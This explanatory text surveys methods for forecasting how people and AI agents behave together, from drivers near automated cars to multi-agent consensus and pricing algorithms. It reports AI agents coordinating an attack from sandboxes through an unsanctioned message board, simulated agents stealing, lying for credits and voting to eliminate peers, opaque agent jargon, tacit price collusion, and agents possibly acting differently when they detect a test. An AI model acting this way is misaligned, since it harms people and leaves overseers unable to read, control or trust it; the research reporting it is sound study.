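Drivers imitated cars they took for ordinary traffic. When they knew that a cautious car was automated, they seem to have taken advantage of its caution. The same software update could therefore make people drive more or less carefully, depending on whether a visible sensor on the roof shows them that the car is automated.

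In the field test, drivers pulled out closer in front of recognisable automated cars than in front of ordinary ones, and cut in closer after overtaking them. They cut in closer still after reading favourable information about the technology. Reddy concludes that the response to recognised vehicles depends on trust. The effect of the information supports this, because the cars stayed the same.

Drivers in the simulator also kept a shorter time gap behind a car that looked automated. In the hypothetical lane used earlier, people did the reverse, keeping 2.0 seconds behind automated cars. If they kept 1.4 seconds instead, the lane would carry 2,667 cars an hour at p = 0.5 rather than 2,400.

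Reddy then used the measured behaviour in a simulation of traffic at a junction where a side road meets a main road. According to the thesis's Dutch summary, taking drivers' adaptation into account raised the delay on the side road by up to 75 per cent when p = 0.75 and the automated cars drove less defensively. A forecast that ignored adaptation would then have been up to 43 per cent too low. According to the English summary, however, such a forecast underestimates the delay by about 75 per cent, which, taken literally, would mean that the true delay was four times the forecast. Either error would be large enough to matter to a road authority.

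The thesis shows that a laboratory measurement of how people respond can be used to forecast a collective result, which few of the game experiments attempt. But the measurements come from people who had just encountered the technology, and Reddy warns that long-term behaviour could be very different.

### Rules from psychology and economics

Forecasters can model how people respond to machines by applying general rules of human choice. In prospect theory, for example, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

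Suppose that working with a machine brings a gain of 10 if it does its part and a loss of 6 if it fails, while refusing brings nothing. Someone who maximises her expected payoff will work with the machine if she thinks it is more than 37.5 per cent likely to succeed. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, which is an estimate that Tversky and Kahneman made in 1992, she will want 57.4 per cent. (This leaves out the rest of the theory, including the distorted probabilities.)

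Modellers have simulated matrix games, in which a table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions, between prospect-theory players and AI agents that maximise expected utility. In some games the prospect-theory players were barely distinguishable from expected-utility maximisers, while in others they behaved quite differently. In the example, the two rules disagree only if the estimated chance of success is between 37.5 and 57.4 per cent, which suggests one reason why the results vary. Such simulations show what would happen if people followed a rule, but they provide no evidence that real people follow it when they face a machine, because the simulated people are formulas.

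The approach needs little data and works for machines that nobody has built yet. But prospect theory doesn't specify what people expect of a machine or how much weight they give to its payoff, so the modeller still has to supply q and ρ. Ryan Oprea found that people show the pattern of choices prospect theory describes even when a task involves no risk, which suggests that they fall into it because the calculation is hard. Other researchers dispute this and think his participants misunderstood the payoffs. If Oprea is right, people who have an AI assistant to do the sums might stop behaving as prospect theory predicts.

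### Parameters from laboratory games

Another way is to estimate the response to machines directly. Anwar and Georgalos did this by assuming that each player follows one strategy from a list but sometimes slips. In a simple version of the method, the probability of one person's observed choices is

Σ φₖ × β^(mₖ) × (1 − β)^(nₖ)

Here φₖ is the share of people who use strategy k, and β is the probability that a player follows her strategy in any given round. Her choices agreed with strategy k in mₖ rounds and disagreed with it in nₖ rounds. A search program finds the shares that make everybody's choices most likely.

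When people could chat before every round, their most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Forty per cent of people who faced a human used it, and none of those who faced the model did. Against the model, 40 per cent of people cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent against a human.

If the partner never defects, however, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator make the same choices, so mₖ and nₖ are equal and the data can't determine the shares. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and Anwar and Georgalos warn that their estimates don't cleanly separate the two strategies. A forecaster would need to distinguish them if the model's next version were less cooperative. If it defected at random in one round in ten, for example, tit-for-tat players would answer each defection with one of their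 own, while unconditional cooperators would keep cooperating. An experimenter can tell the two types apart by making the machine defect on purpose, but this would be unacceptable on a public road.

Researchers can obtain estimates like these from real encounters with machines before deployment, but each estimate is specific to one machine in one game. Labelling a partner as a machine reduced cooperation by about ten points in the 2019 experiment, while people who could chat cooperated about eight points more with a machine than with a human. A model meant to cover both results must include at least communication and the machine's record as inputs, and estimating it would take many more experiments than anyone has run.

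### Language models in place of people

A language model can stand in for human participants and answer in minutes. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) ran several classic economic experiments on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for about 50 dollars in total. In one, the model divided money between itself and another person. When Horton told it to care only about equality, the total or itself, it chose accordingly, but less capable versions mostly made the same choice whatever he told them.

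Joon Sung Park and colleagues went further in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) and modelled particular individuals. They recorded interviews of about two hours with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the team divided the model's accuracy by the participants' consistency:

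normalised accuracy = agreement between model and person / agreement of the person with herself two weeks later

On a standard survey of attitudes, the interview-based agents' answers matched people's answers 68.85 per cent of the time. When people took the survey twice, their own answers matched 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of 0.85. Models that knew only a person's demographic details scored 0.71. In economic games, where the team used correlations instead of agreement, the interview-based agents' normalised score was only 0.66. These games are the part of the study closest to the experiments above, though they were ordinary games between people.

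In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published a language model trained on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. In a 2026 revision of his paper, written with Filippas and Manning, Horton fitted a mixture of agents, instructed to be selfish, fair-minded or efficiency-minded, to simple games. These agents then predicted human choices in more complicated two-stage games far better than a model without such instructions. In related work by Manning and Horton, adding hobbies or favourite television programmes to the agents' descriptions did little to help, which suggests that the improvement came from the theory in the instructions.

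The size of an effect is harder to get right than its direction. The 2026 revision also simulated employers hiring a dishwasher, using 43 models. A minimum wage raised the wage of the person hired by 1.31 dollars an hour, or by 1.98 dollars if the prompt included the wage dishwashers typically ask for. Real employers might also react to that information, but a forecaster would have to know which prompt matches the situation being forecast.

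Critics have found that language models used in place of people behave in systematically different ways. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), language-model agents in economic simulations are less averse to losses than people and discount future rewards more heavily. In the guessing game, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, while the students averaged 29 when playing against each other. These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better at such a well-known game.

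### Can a stand-in reason about new conditions?

Horton and his co-authors claim in the 2026 revision that language-model agents are less susceptible to the Lucas critique, because they can reason about changes in their environment instead of following hard-coded rules. The claim has some merit, since a language model can respond to the sentence "the car behind you has no driver", which a formula with a fixed time gap can't do.

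To meet the Lucas critique, agents have to change their behaviour as people would, not merely change it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some agents failed to do this. People cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, since a partner then has more opportunity to retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos summarise earlier research in which the probability of continuation hardly affected GPT-3.5's cooperation and did not affect GPT-4's. These models could reason about the game in words but failed to adjust to one of the conditions that matter most to people. It is unclear whether current models still fail in this way.

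The more serious objection is that language models are themselves fitted to data, mostly text from a world with few AI agents. That text contains much more about how people bargain with each other than about how they behave after a year among automated traders or driverless cars, and its accounts of the latter are often prediction or fiction. A model might therefore imitate a first encounter quite well, including the mistaken beliefs people bring to it, but miss the kind of reversal that Jiang and colleagues observed once people had some experience.

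People don't always do what they say they will. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection. A model trained on what people write could easily overestimate how often they carry out such threats. Horton answers this general worry by arguing that the training text also includes candid reasoning and records of what people bought. That is true of shopping, but much less so of merging in front of a driverless car.

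The 2026 revision illustrates the problem with a language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in New York. The model predicted new routes very accurately, but the street map implied by its answers left out real streets and included invented ones, and its predictions became far worse when the researchers added detours. Horton and his co-authors reply that the largest models may not share this weakness, and that clear instructions can make up for a poor map. This works for traffic rules, but in a forecast of a mixed population, an instruction such as "you leave less room in front of automated cars" would already contain the answer the modeller wanted from the simulation.

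They acknowledge that no statistical procedure can guarantee good performance in a new setting without a correct causal model, and that simulations are most trustworthy where the training text is rich. Their claim is best understood as one about flexibility. Language-model agents can respond to conditions that a fixed rule can't represent, but someone still has to check those responses against how people respond.

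Researchers can use prediction-powered inference, a method recommended in the revision, to correct a large simulated sample with a small human one. Suppose simulated drivers leave an average gap of 1.5 seconds across 10,000 situations. In 200 of these situations, the researchers also measure real drivers, who leave an average of 0.2 seconds more than the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 1.7 seconds, and it is free of systematic error as long as the 200 situations are a random sample of the 10,000. For a road at p = 0.5, the real drivers would have to be used to such a road. Until one exists, researchers can only use a driving simulator to test people who are used to today's traffic, and assume that longer experience of the new conditions wouldn't change the correction much.

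## Modelling the AI agents

A developer can simulate a mixed population using the real AI agents instead of models of them. A company can copy the software that will drive its cars or bargain for its customers and run it thousands of times, or fill a whole market with copies of one agent. It can also restart a scene from the same moment with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person, who would remember the first run.

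If modellers had been able to run the manufacturers' own cruise-control software, their early forecasts would probably have been less optimistic. With AI agents, it is mainly the developers who can run the actual system before deployment. Anyone can pay to use a leading language model, but an outsider rarely knows what instructions and tools other firms will give it.

### Specifying an agent

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or messages. To describe one, a forecaster needs to know the exact model and version, the agent's instructions and tools, and how much it remembers of earlier encounters. The forecaster also needs to know what the agent's principals (the people or organisations it acts for) want, and which other developers' agents it will meet.

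Even the wording of a choice can change what agents choose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in a group and asked which of two opinions they supported. When the opinions had meaningless names such as "k" and "z", most models tended to follow the majority. When the names were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that they did not reliably follow even a unanimous group.

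The principals' goals are the hardest part to specify because they come from people. The same model may bargain for a buyer and for a seller under opposite instructions, and before deployment nobody knows what most customers will ask for. So even a simulation that contains only real AI agents depends on a forecast of human behaviour.

The forecaster must also specify which agents can communicate, and developers can be wrong about this even for their own agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents were involved, all running in separate sandboxes that should have isolated them.

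### Shared models and shared mistakes

Agents that never communicate can still act alike if they run on the same model. Suppose that n trading agents each estimate what a share is worth, and that the market price follows the average of their estimates. Let v be the variance of one agent's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of all the errors contains n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

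v × (1/n + r(1 − 1/n))

As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the variance approaches rv. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that a single agent has a typical error (the square root of the variance) of £10.

| Number of agents | Typical error of the average, r = 0 | Typical error of the average, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 10 | £3.16 | £6.08 |
| 100 | £1.00 | £5.54 |
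| 1,000 | £0.32 | £5.48 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents do only slightly better than ten, and adding more can never do better than three or four independent agents would. A mix of developers reduces the typical error. It falls to £4.08 if three developers have equal shares of a large market and the correlation is 0.3 between agents from the same developer but 0.1 between agents from different ones.

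In a large market that also includes people whose errors are independent, the error that remains is proportional to the automated share. It is only £0.55 at p = 0.1 but £2.74 at p = 0.5. A model fitted early in deployment could easily miss it. (People's errors are correlated too, since they read the same news, so a real market would have some shared error even at p = 0.)

A developer can estimate r before deployment by giving many agents the same problems with known answers. But r also depends on the agents' situation. Giving the agents different instructions or information usually lowers it, and contact between them can raise it greatly.

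### Agreement without a reason

De Marzo and colleagues studied an extreme case in which agents choose between two opinions and have no reason to prefer either. Half the group starts with each opinion. The simulation then repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it everyone else's current opinion and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them to agree.

Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

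P(m) = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 2 joins the majority 69 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3.5 does so 80 per cent of the time.

Once all the agents have chosen again, m will be roughly tanh(βm), which is close to βm while m is small. So if β is greater than 1, a lead that arose by chance grows, much as a dip in speed grows along an unstable line of cars. In both cases, a modeller can measure how one agent responds and then calculate what the group will do.

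Full agreement requires a larger β. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one if

β > (ln N)/2

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same condition with a more careful argument. With β = 2, a group of 50 has 0.9 dissenters on average and often reaches full agreement, while a group of 1,000 has 18 on average and almost never does.

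For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a critical size above which full agreement became very unlikely. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for the largest groups is limited. GPT-4 Turbo's result at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. De Marzo and colleagues inferred that groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents can agree because the model's majority force was still above the required 3.5 at that size.

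They compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 members of informal human groups, but keeping up friendships is very different from reading a list of letters, as the agents do. De Marzo himself told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

The critical size may also falsely reassure forecasters, because it concerns only unanimity. In the group of 1,000 with β = 2, about 98 per cent of the agents hold the same opinion. If the two opinions were "buy" and "sell", the 18 dissenters would make little difference to the price.

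The reason for the limit is also uncertain. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the results and attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a strong majority (m = 0.5) in a list of any length, but they get worse at recognising a weak one as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation and found no major difference in simple counting tasks when they varied the model or the length of the list. Both findings could be right if models can count when asked to but don't when asked only for an opinion. In that case, displaying the totals above the list might allow much larger groups to agree, so a small change to a website could make the forecast wrong.

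Other ways of communicating can even prevent agreement. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on a network choose between red and blue, and agreement is measured by the size of the largest connected group with one colour. Most of the openly available models formed smaller groups when neighbouring agents could communicate than when they couldn't. With communication, their groups were usually no larger than those of agents that chose colours at random, and sometimes smaller. These agents had competing preferences, unlike the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' work, so the studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a forecaster can't assume contact between agents leads to agreement.

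### Bias that appears only in a group

De Marzo and colleagues kept swapping the names of the two opinions at random to remove any preference for one of them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) left such preferences in and studied which option won. Its 24 agents met in random pairs, and each named a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told it belonged to a larger group.

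Groups of agents settled on a single letter with every model tested, and within about 15 rounds with all but the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. But groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no significant preference when tested alone.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third encounter, the figure was 56.3 per cent. The increase came from how the model responded to its record of earlier encounters. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The imbalance grew in later encounters because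 agents met M more and more often.

In a sense, the single agent already had the bias, since these percentages come from giving one agent particular histories. The usual test missed it because the agent's memory was empty. A more thorough test is possible with two letters, since five encounters with four possible outcomes each make only 1,024 histories. With ten letters there are ten billion histories, so the practical way to find out which ones occur is to run the whole group.

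Ashery and colleagues also measured how many agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They added committed agents that always used the other letter. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent for such minorities. Among the AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. A forecaster who applied the human figure to AI agents could therefore set the threshold too high or too low.

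These results are more solid than many in the field because the main experiments used 20 to 40 runs for each model and the groups behaved much the same when the prompts were varied. But every agent in a group ran on the same model, and the conventions were arbitrary letters, so the experiments give little idea of how strong such biases would be when the choice has consequences or when agents from several developers interact.

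### Simulated markets

In markets, agents have conflicting goals and their choices affect who gets what. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces an open-source simulation from Microsoft in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. They search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and complete transactions. The simulation measures the economic benefit of the trades and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

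If researchers invent a market and write down what each customer wants and what each business offers, they can calculate the best possible deal and measure how far short of it the agents fell. They can also replace the customers' agents with a newer model and keep everything else the same. But the customers' wishes are synthetic, so the results can't show what real customers would ask for, or whether they would go back to an agent that had bought them the wrong thing.

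Microsoft has also observed risks that arise only in networks of agents, such as false claims that gain credibility as other agents repeat them.

### Emergence World

The simulations described so far last for a limited number of encounters, but Emergence, a New York company that sells AI agents to businesses, has run much longer ones. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. The agents could trade, write, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools. They had to obtain energy to survive, and the rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. The towns differed only in the underlying model. These are the company's own results. According to Verdict, the source of the crime figures for the Grok and Gemini towns, the company argues that such agents need a separate safety layer based on mathematical verification.

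| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The ranking of the models depends heavily on the measure. The Claude town had no crimes but the most verified deceptions (18, excluding 11 cases that the agents had declared to be experiments). In nearly all of the 18, an agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none left.

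Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and give figures from one representative run of each. They report that the general outcome was the same every time. If "several" means three, an outcome that occurs in 37 per cent of runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of occurring in all three. With 20 runs, an outcome would have to occur in 86 per cent of runs to have the same chance of occurring in all of them. The ten agents in a town aren't ten independent observations, since one agent's theft may provoke the next. A few runs can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

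The most important claim for mixed populations is that agents behave differently depending on who is around them. Agents running on Grok committed crimes in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. However, the Grok town collapsed within four days, so the agents' circumstances differed as much as their neighbours did. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere they praise two Claude agents in the same mixed town for continuing their research among a majority that often broke the rules.

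They also suggest that Claude agents began to break the rules in the mixed town. The evidence is three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. Agents running on the same model differed much more from one another. In the mixed town, one of the three Gemini agents committed crimes in 7.8 per cent of its actions and another in 0.6 per cent. The average for Gemini agents was 4.2 per cent there and 5.3 per cent in their own town. Because agents varied so much within a single run, a change of about one percentage point between towns is weak evidence that the mix of agents affected their behaviour.

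Akkil and colleagues also observed that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and they propose that early data could predict long-term outcomes. However, they noticed this pattern after the runs had ended. To test it, they would need to record predictions a few days into new runs and then check them against the outcomes.

In September 2026 Emergence published a second experiment, with eight towns, newer models and, in most towns, 16 days of observation. The town running on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. Two versions of Grok have now failed at about the same point in the simulation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The cause could still be mundane, such as how the model handles the simulation's energy rules. This time the company also exposed the agents to phishing and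 misinformation. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that some accepted false information without checking it and voted to eliminate another agent.

The agents also developed their own jargon. In one town, the phrase "ledger remembers who", a reminder that past actions stay on record, appeared almost 5,000 times. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* reports that 40 per cent of messages in the Gemini town were unintelligible, 35 per cent in the OpenAI town and 30 per cent in the Claude town. La Nación gives higher figures, up to nearly 55 per cent for Gemini, which may be peaks rather than averages. Both sets of figures rest on the judgements of other language models, and people might have understood more or fewer of the messages.

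Baronchelli, who co-authored the experiment with letters, connects the two results in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). He and others had studied how shared words spread, for twenty years in simple models and then in groups of people and of language models. Theory and small experiments had given good reason to expect that long-running groups of agents would develop conventions, but they did not show which phrases would spread or how hard outsiders would find them to understand. A regulator who wants to read the agents' messages would especially need to know the second.

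### What simulations without people leave out

A population of agents alone has p = 1, while most deployments will begin close to p = 0. Results need not change steadily between the two. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups played a collaborative description game in which LLM agents made up between 0 and 75 per cent of the players. The strength of consensus was 0.695 in groups of people alone and 8 per cent higher when 12.5 per cent of the players were agents. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted to the other and consensus weakened. At high shares, consensus was about as strong as at 12.5 per cent.

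The two scores are similar, even though the agents adapted to the people's way of describing things when there were few agents, and the people adapted to the agents' way when there were many. Simulations without people can't show what share of agents it takes for people to start adapting, because that share depends on both the people and the agents.

The stakes in these simulations are also artificial. Nobody loses money when an agent loses 50 points or runs out of credits. With real money involved, customers would complain, principals would rewrite instructions, and companies would switch off agents that performed badly. These reactions might stop a harmful pattern early, or create another if everyone gave their agents the same new instruction. A capable agent might also recognise that the town or market is a simulation and behave differently because of it.

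Data from real networks of agents would avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to interpret. Moltbook, a discussion site reserved for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that an account there might belong to a real agent, a hijacked one, one that follows a person's script, or a person. A researcher who saw a convention spread on the site couldn't be sure that agents had started it.

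Results are also specific to the model versions tested. The newest models that De Marzo and colleagues and Ashery and colleagues tested date from mid-2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. De Marzo and colleagues found that the critical group size rose exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test, which suggests that current models could agree in far larger groups. However, this extrapolates from a handful of models, and the sizes of the committed minorities that Ashery and colleagues measured followed no such simple trend.

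A developer can rerun a simulation for each new version of its agent much more cheaply than anyone can repeat an experiment with people. Checking an older result is harder because providers retire old versions, and Akkil and colleagues warn that this may prevent others from reproducing their towns exactly. If a population includes agents from several developers, each developer would also have to rerun its simulations whenever another updated its agent, preferably before the new version reached the public.

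## Learning, imitation and adoption

Software updates are only one way a population changes after a forecast. People copy neighbours who do well, pricing programs revise their rules after each sale, and owners switch off machines that lose money. The earlier discussion of performative prediction covered one company refitting one model. When the whole population adapts at once, a forecaster also needs an equation for how behaviour changes from its starting point.

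### Imitating success beside fixed machines

In the simplest case, people imitate successful strategies while the machines keep a fixed policy. In the stag hunt, for example, playing stag yields 4 if the partner also plays stag and 0 otherwise, while playing hare always yields 3. Suppose that machines make up a fraction p of a large population and always play stag, that a fraction x of the people play stag, and that everyone meets partners at random. A partner then plays stag with probability p + (1 − p)x, so playing stag yields 4(p + (1 − p)x) on average.

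Now suppose that each person occasionally compares her payoff with that of another person picked at random. If he is doing better, she adopts his choice with a probability proportional to the difference. Comparisons between people who play differently happen at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), so in suitable units of time

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (4(p + (1 − p)x) − 3)

This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that multiply according to their payoffs. Stag spreads if the last bracket is positive, which means

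x > (0.75 − p)/(1 − p)

If 60 per cent of people start with stag, the outcome depends on p as follows.

| Automated share p | Fraction of people who must play stag for it to spread | People who play stag in the end | Everyone who plays stag in the end, including machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
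| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation, which here means playing stag, collapses when the share of machines, p, is below 0.375 and spreads when p is above it. An analyst who had only the final results for values of p up to 0.3 would see that the share of the population playing stag equals the share of machines. She would forecast 40 per cent at p = 0.4, but everyone ends up playing stag at that value.

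She could do better by measuring how quickly people give up stag at the beginning. At x = 0.6, the rate of change is 0.24 × (1.6p − 0.6), which is linear in p and reaches zero at p = 0.375. Two early measurements, at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, would be enough to find the threshold without any theory, as long as both populations started at 60 per cent. Connecting short experiments with long-run dynamics is unusually easy in this example, but Han and colleagues consider it one of the main open questions about mixed populations.

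The outcome also depends on the order of events, so the same automated share p can go with full cooperation or none. If the machines arrive slowly, people may have nearly abandoned stag by the time p reaches 0.375. Once only 5 per cent of people still play stag, it recovers only if p exceeds about 0.74. But once nearly everyone plays stag, it will survive even if the operator removes every machine.

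The model assumes that people can see how well others are doing. Traders sometimes can, but drivers mostly can't. It also assumes that people copy only other people. If they also copied successful machines, stag would spread faster above the threshold, but the threshold wouldn't change, because it depends only on which choice has the higher payoff.

### When the automated share responds to results

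The owners in this example accept whatever their machines earn. At p = 0.3, a machine earns 2.88 per round at first, slightly less than a hare player, but only 1.20 once people have given up stag. Owners who care about earnings would reprogram or withdraw their machines, so p would fall along with x. An operator could prevent this by covering the owners' losses. The payments could stop once more than three-quarters of people played stag, because stag would then earn more than hare even without machines.

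Adoption can also depend on thresholds. In Thomas Schelling's account of critical mass, each person joins once enough others have. Suppose that one of a hundred shops will adopt a pricing program regardless, another will adopt it once one shop has, a third once two have, and so on. All hundred end up adopting it. But if the shop that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, adoption stops after the first shop, even though a survey of shopkeepers would find almost the same average willingness in both cases.

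Brian Arthur showed that an inferior technology can keep its lead once many people use it, because of learning effects and the advantages of using what others use. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating work to AI can become locked in similarly. Each person may have good reason to rely on AI, but if nobody insists on common standards of checking, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma in which shared standards of knowledge decline. The argument is theoretical and does not give forecasters the automated share at which this would occur.

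### A best share of machines

Adding machines never reduces cooperation in the stag hunt above, but it can in the prisoner's dilemma. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, PNAS, March 2026) finds that cooperation among people is highest when bots make up an intermediate share of a network, about 40 to 50 per cent in the main example.

In one version of their model, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a neighbour a benefit b, and everyone has k neighbours. Some bots reciprocate, rewarding cooperators but giving defectors nothing. Others are neutral and affect nobody's payoff. From time to time, one person copies a human neighbour, with a slight preference for neighbours who earn more. If cooperation would otherwise lose out, reciprocating bots make it the more common choice in the long run when

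p > ((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

With four neighbours and the main example's cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b = 2/7), this threshold is 4.8 per cent. For neutral bots it is 16.7 per cent. Even neutral bots help, because they separate cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them.

With the same values, Fu and colleagues' formula for long-run cooperation gives 42 per cent without bots, 58 per cent when reciprocating bots make up a tenth of the network (p = 0.1), and a peak of about 78 per cent at p = 0.41. Cooperation then falls to 61 per cent at p = 0.8, although their simulations do not match the formula once bots outnumber people. A straight line through the first two figures would reach 100 per cent before p = 0.4. A trend fitted at low p overestimates cooperation in this model but underestimates it in the stag hunt.

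The decline comes from the copying rule. A person with several human neighbours is more likely to copy a successful one. If all but one of her neighbours are bots, she copies the remaining human however badly he is doing. As p approaches 1, people copy each other regardless of success, and cooperation drifts back to 50 per cent. The best share therefore depends partly on the assumption that people never learn from bots, which Fu and colleagues relax in an extension.

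Fu and colleagues also assume that the bots have a fixed policy and sit at random places in the network (the section on networks discusses why placement matters), that every member has the same number of neighbours, that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy, and that people rarely try something new on their own. The cooperation levels from the simulations are averages over four billion updates, or at least five million per person, so they are of little use for predicting a platform's first year. The team also simulated bots run by language models, some of them in well-connected positions, and again found a threshold and a best level. The people in those simulations were programs too, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not change their behaviour in this way.

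### Pricing programs that learn

Shops and petrol stations increasingly use software to set prices. Here the software learns too, and researchers can compare simulations with a real market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price of each firm, which makes 225 possible situations. It kept a table with a number, Q, for each price in each situation, or 3,375 numbers in all. Q estimates the total profit, now and later, from choosing that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated only the number it had just used:

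new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the weight the program gives to the next period compared with the present one. If the old Q is 5.0, the profit is 0.3, and the highest Q in the new situation is 5.2, then with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 the new Q is 5.04. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on the table.

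Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what the firms earn if each sets its best price for a single period, given the other's price. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

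High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) therefore distinguishes prices above the competitive level from collusion, in which the firms' behaviour jointly sustains those prices. Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by forcing one trained program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. When the programs had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level. This is strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude within the simulated market.

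The profit gain was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. The gain fell below 60 per cent when one firm entered and left the market at random. The exact prices were much harder to predict. In 28 per cent of the two-firm runs the programs settled on the same constant price, in 37 per cent they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest prices cycled. Identical programs in identical markets developed different pricing patterns because of chance events during learning.

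### Training time and realism

At a typical setting, learning took about 850,000 periods. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour. At that pace, learning would take 97 years. Prices in the simulation start to rise long before learning ends, but no firm would wait even a small part of that time.

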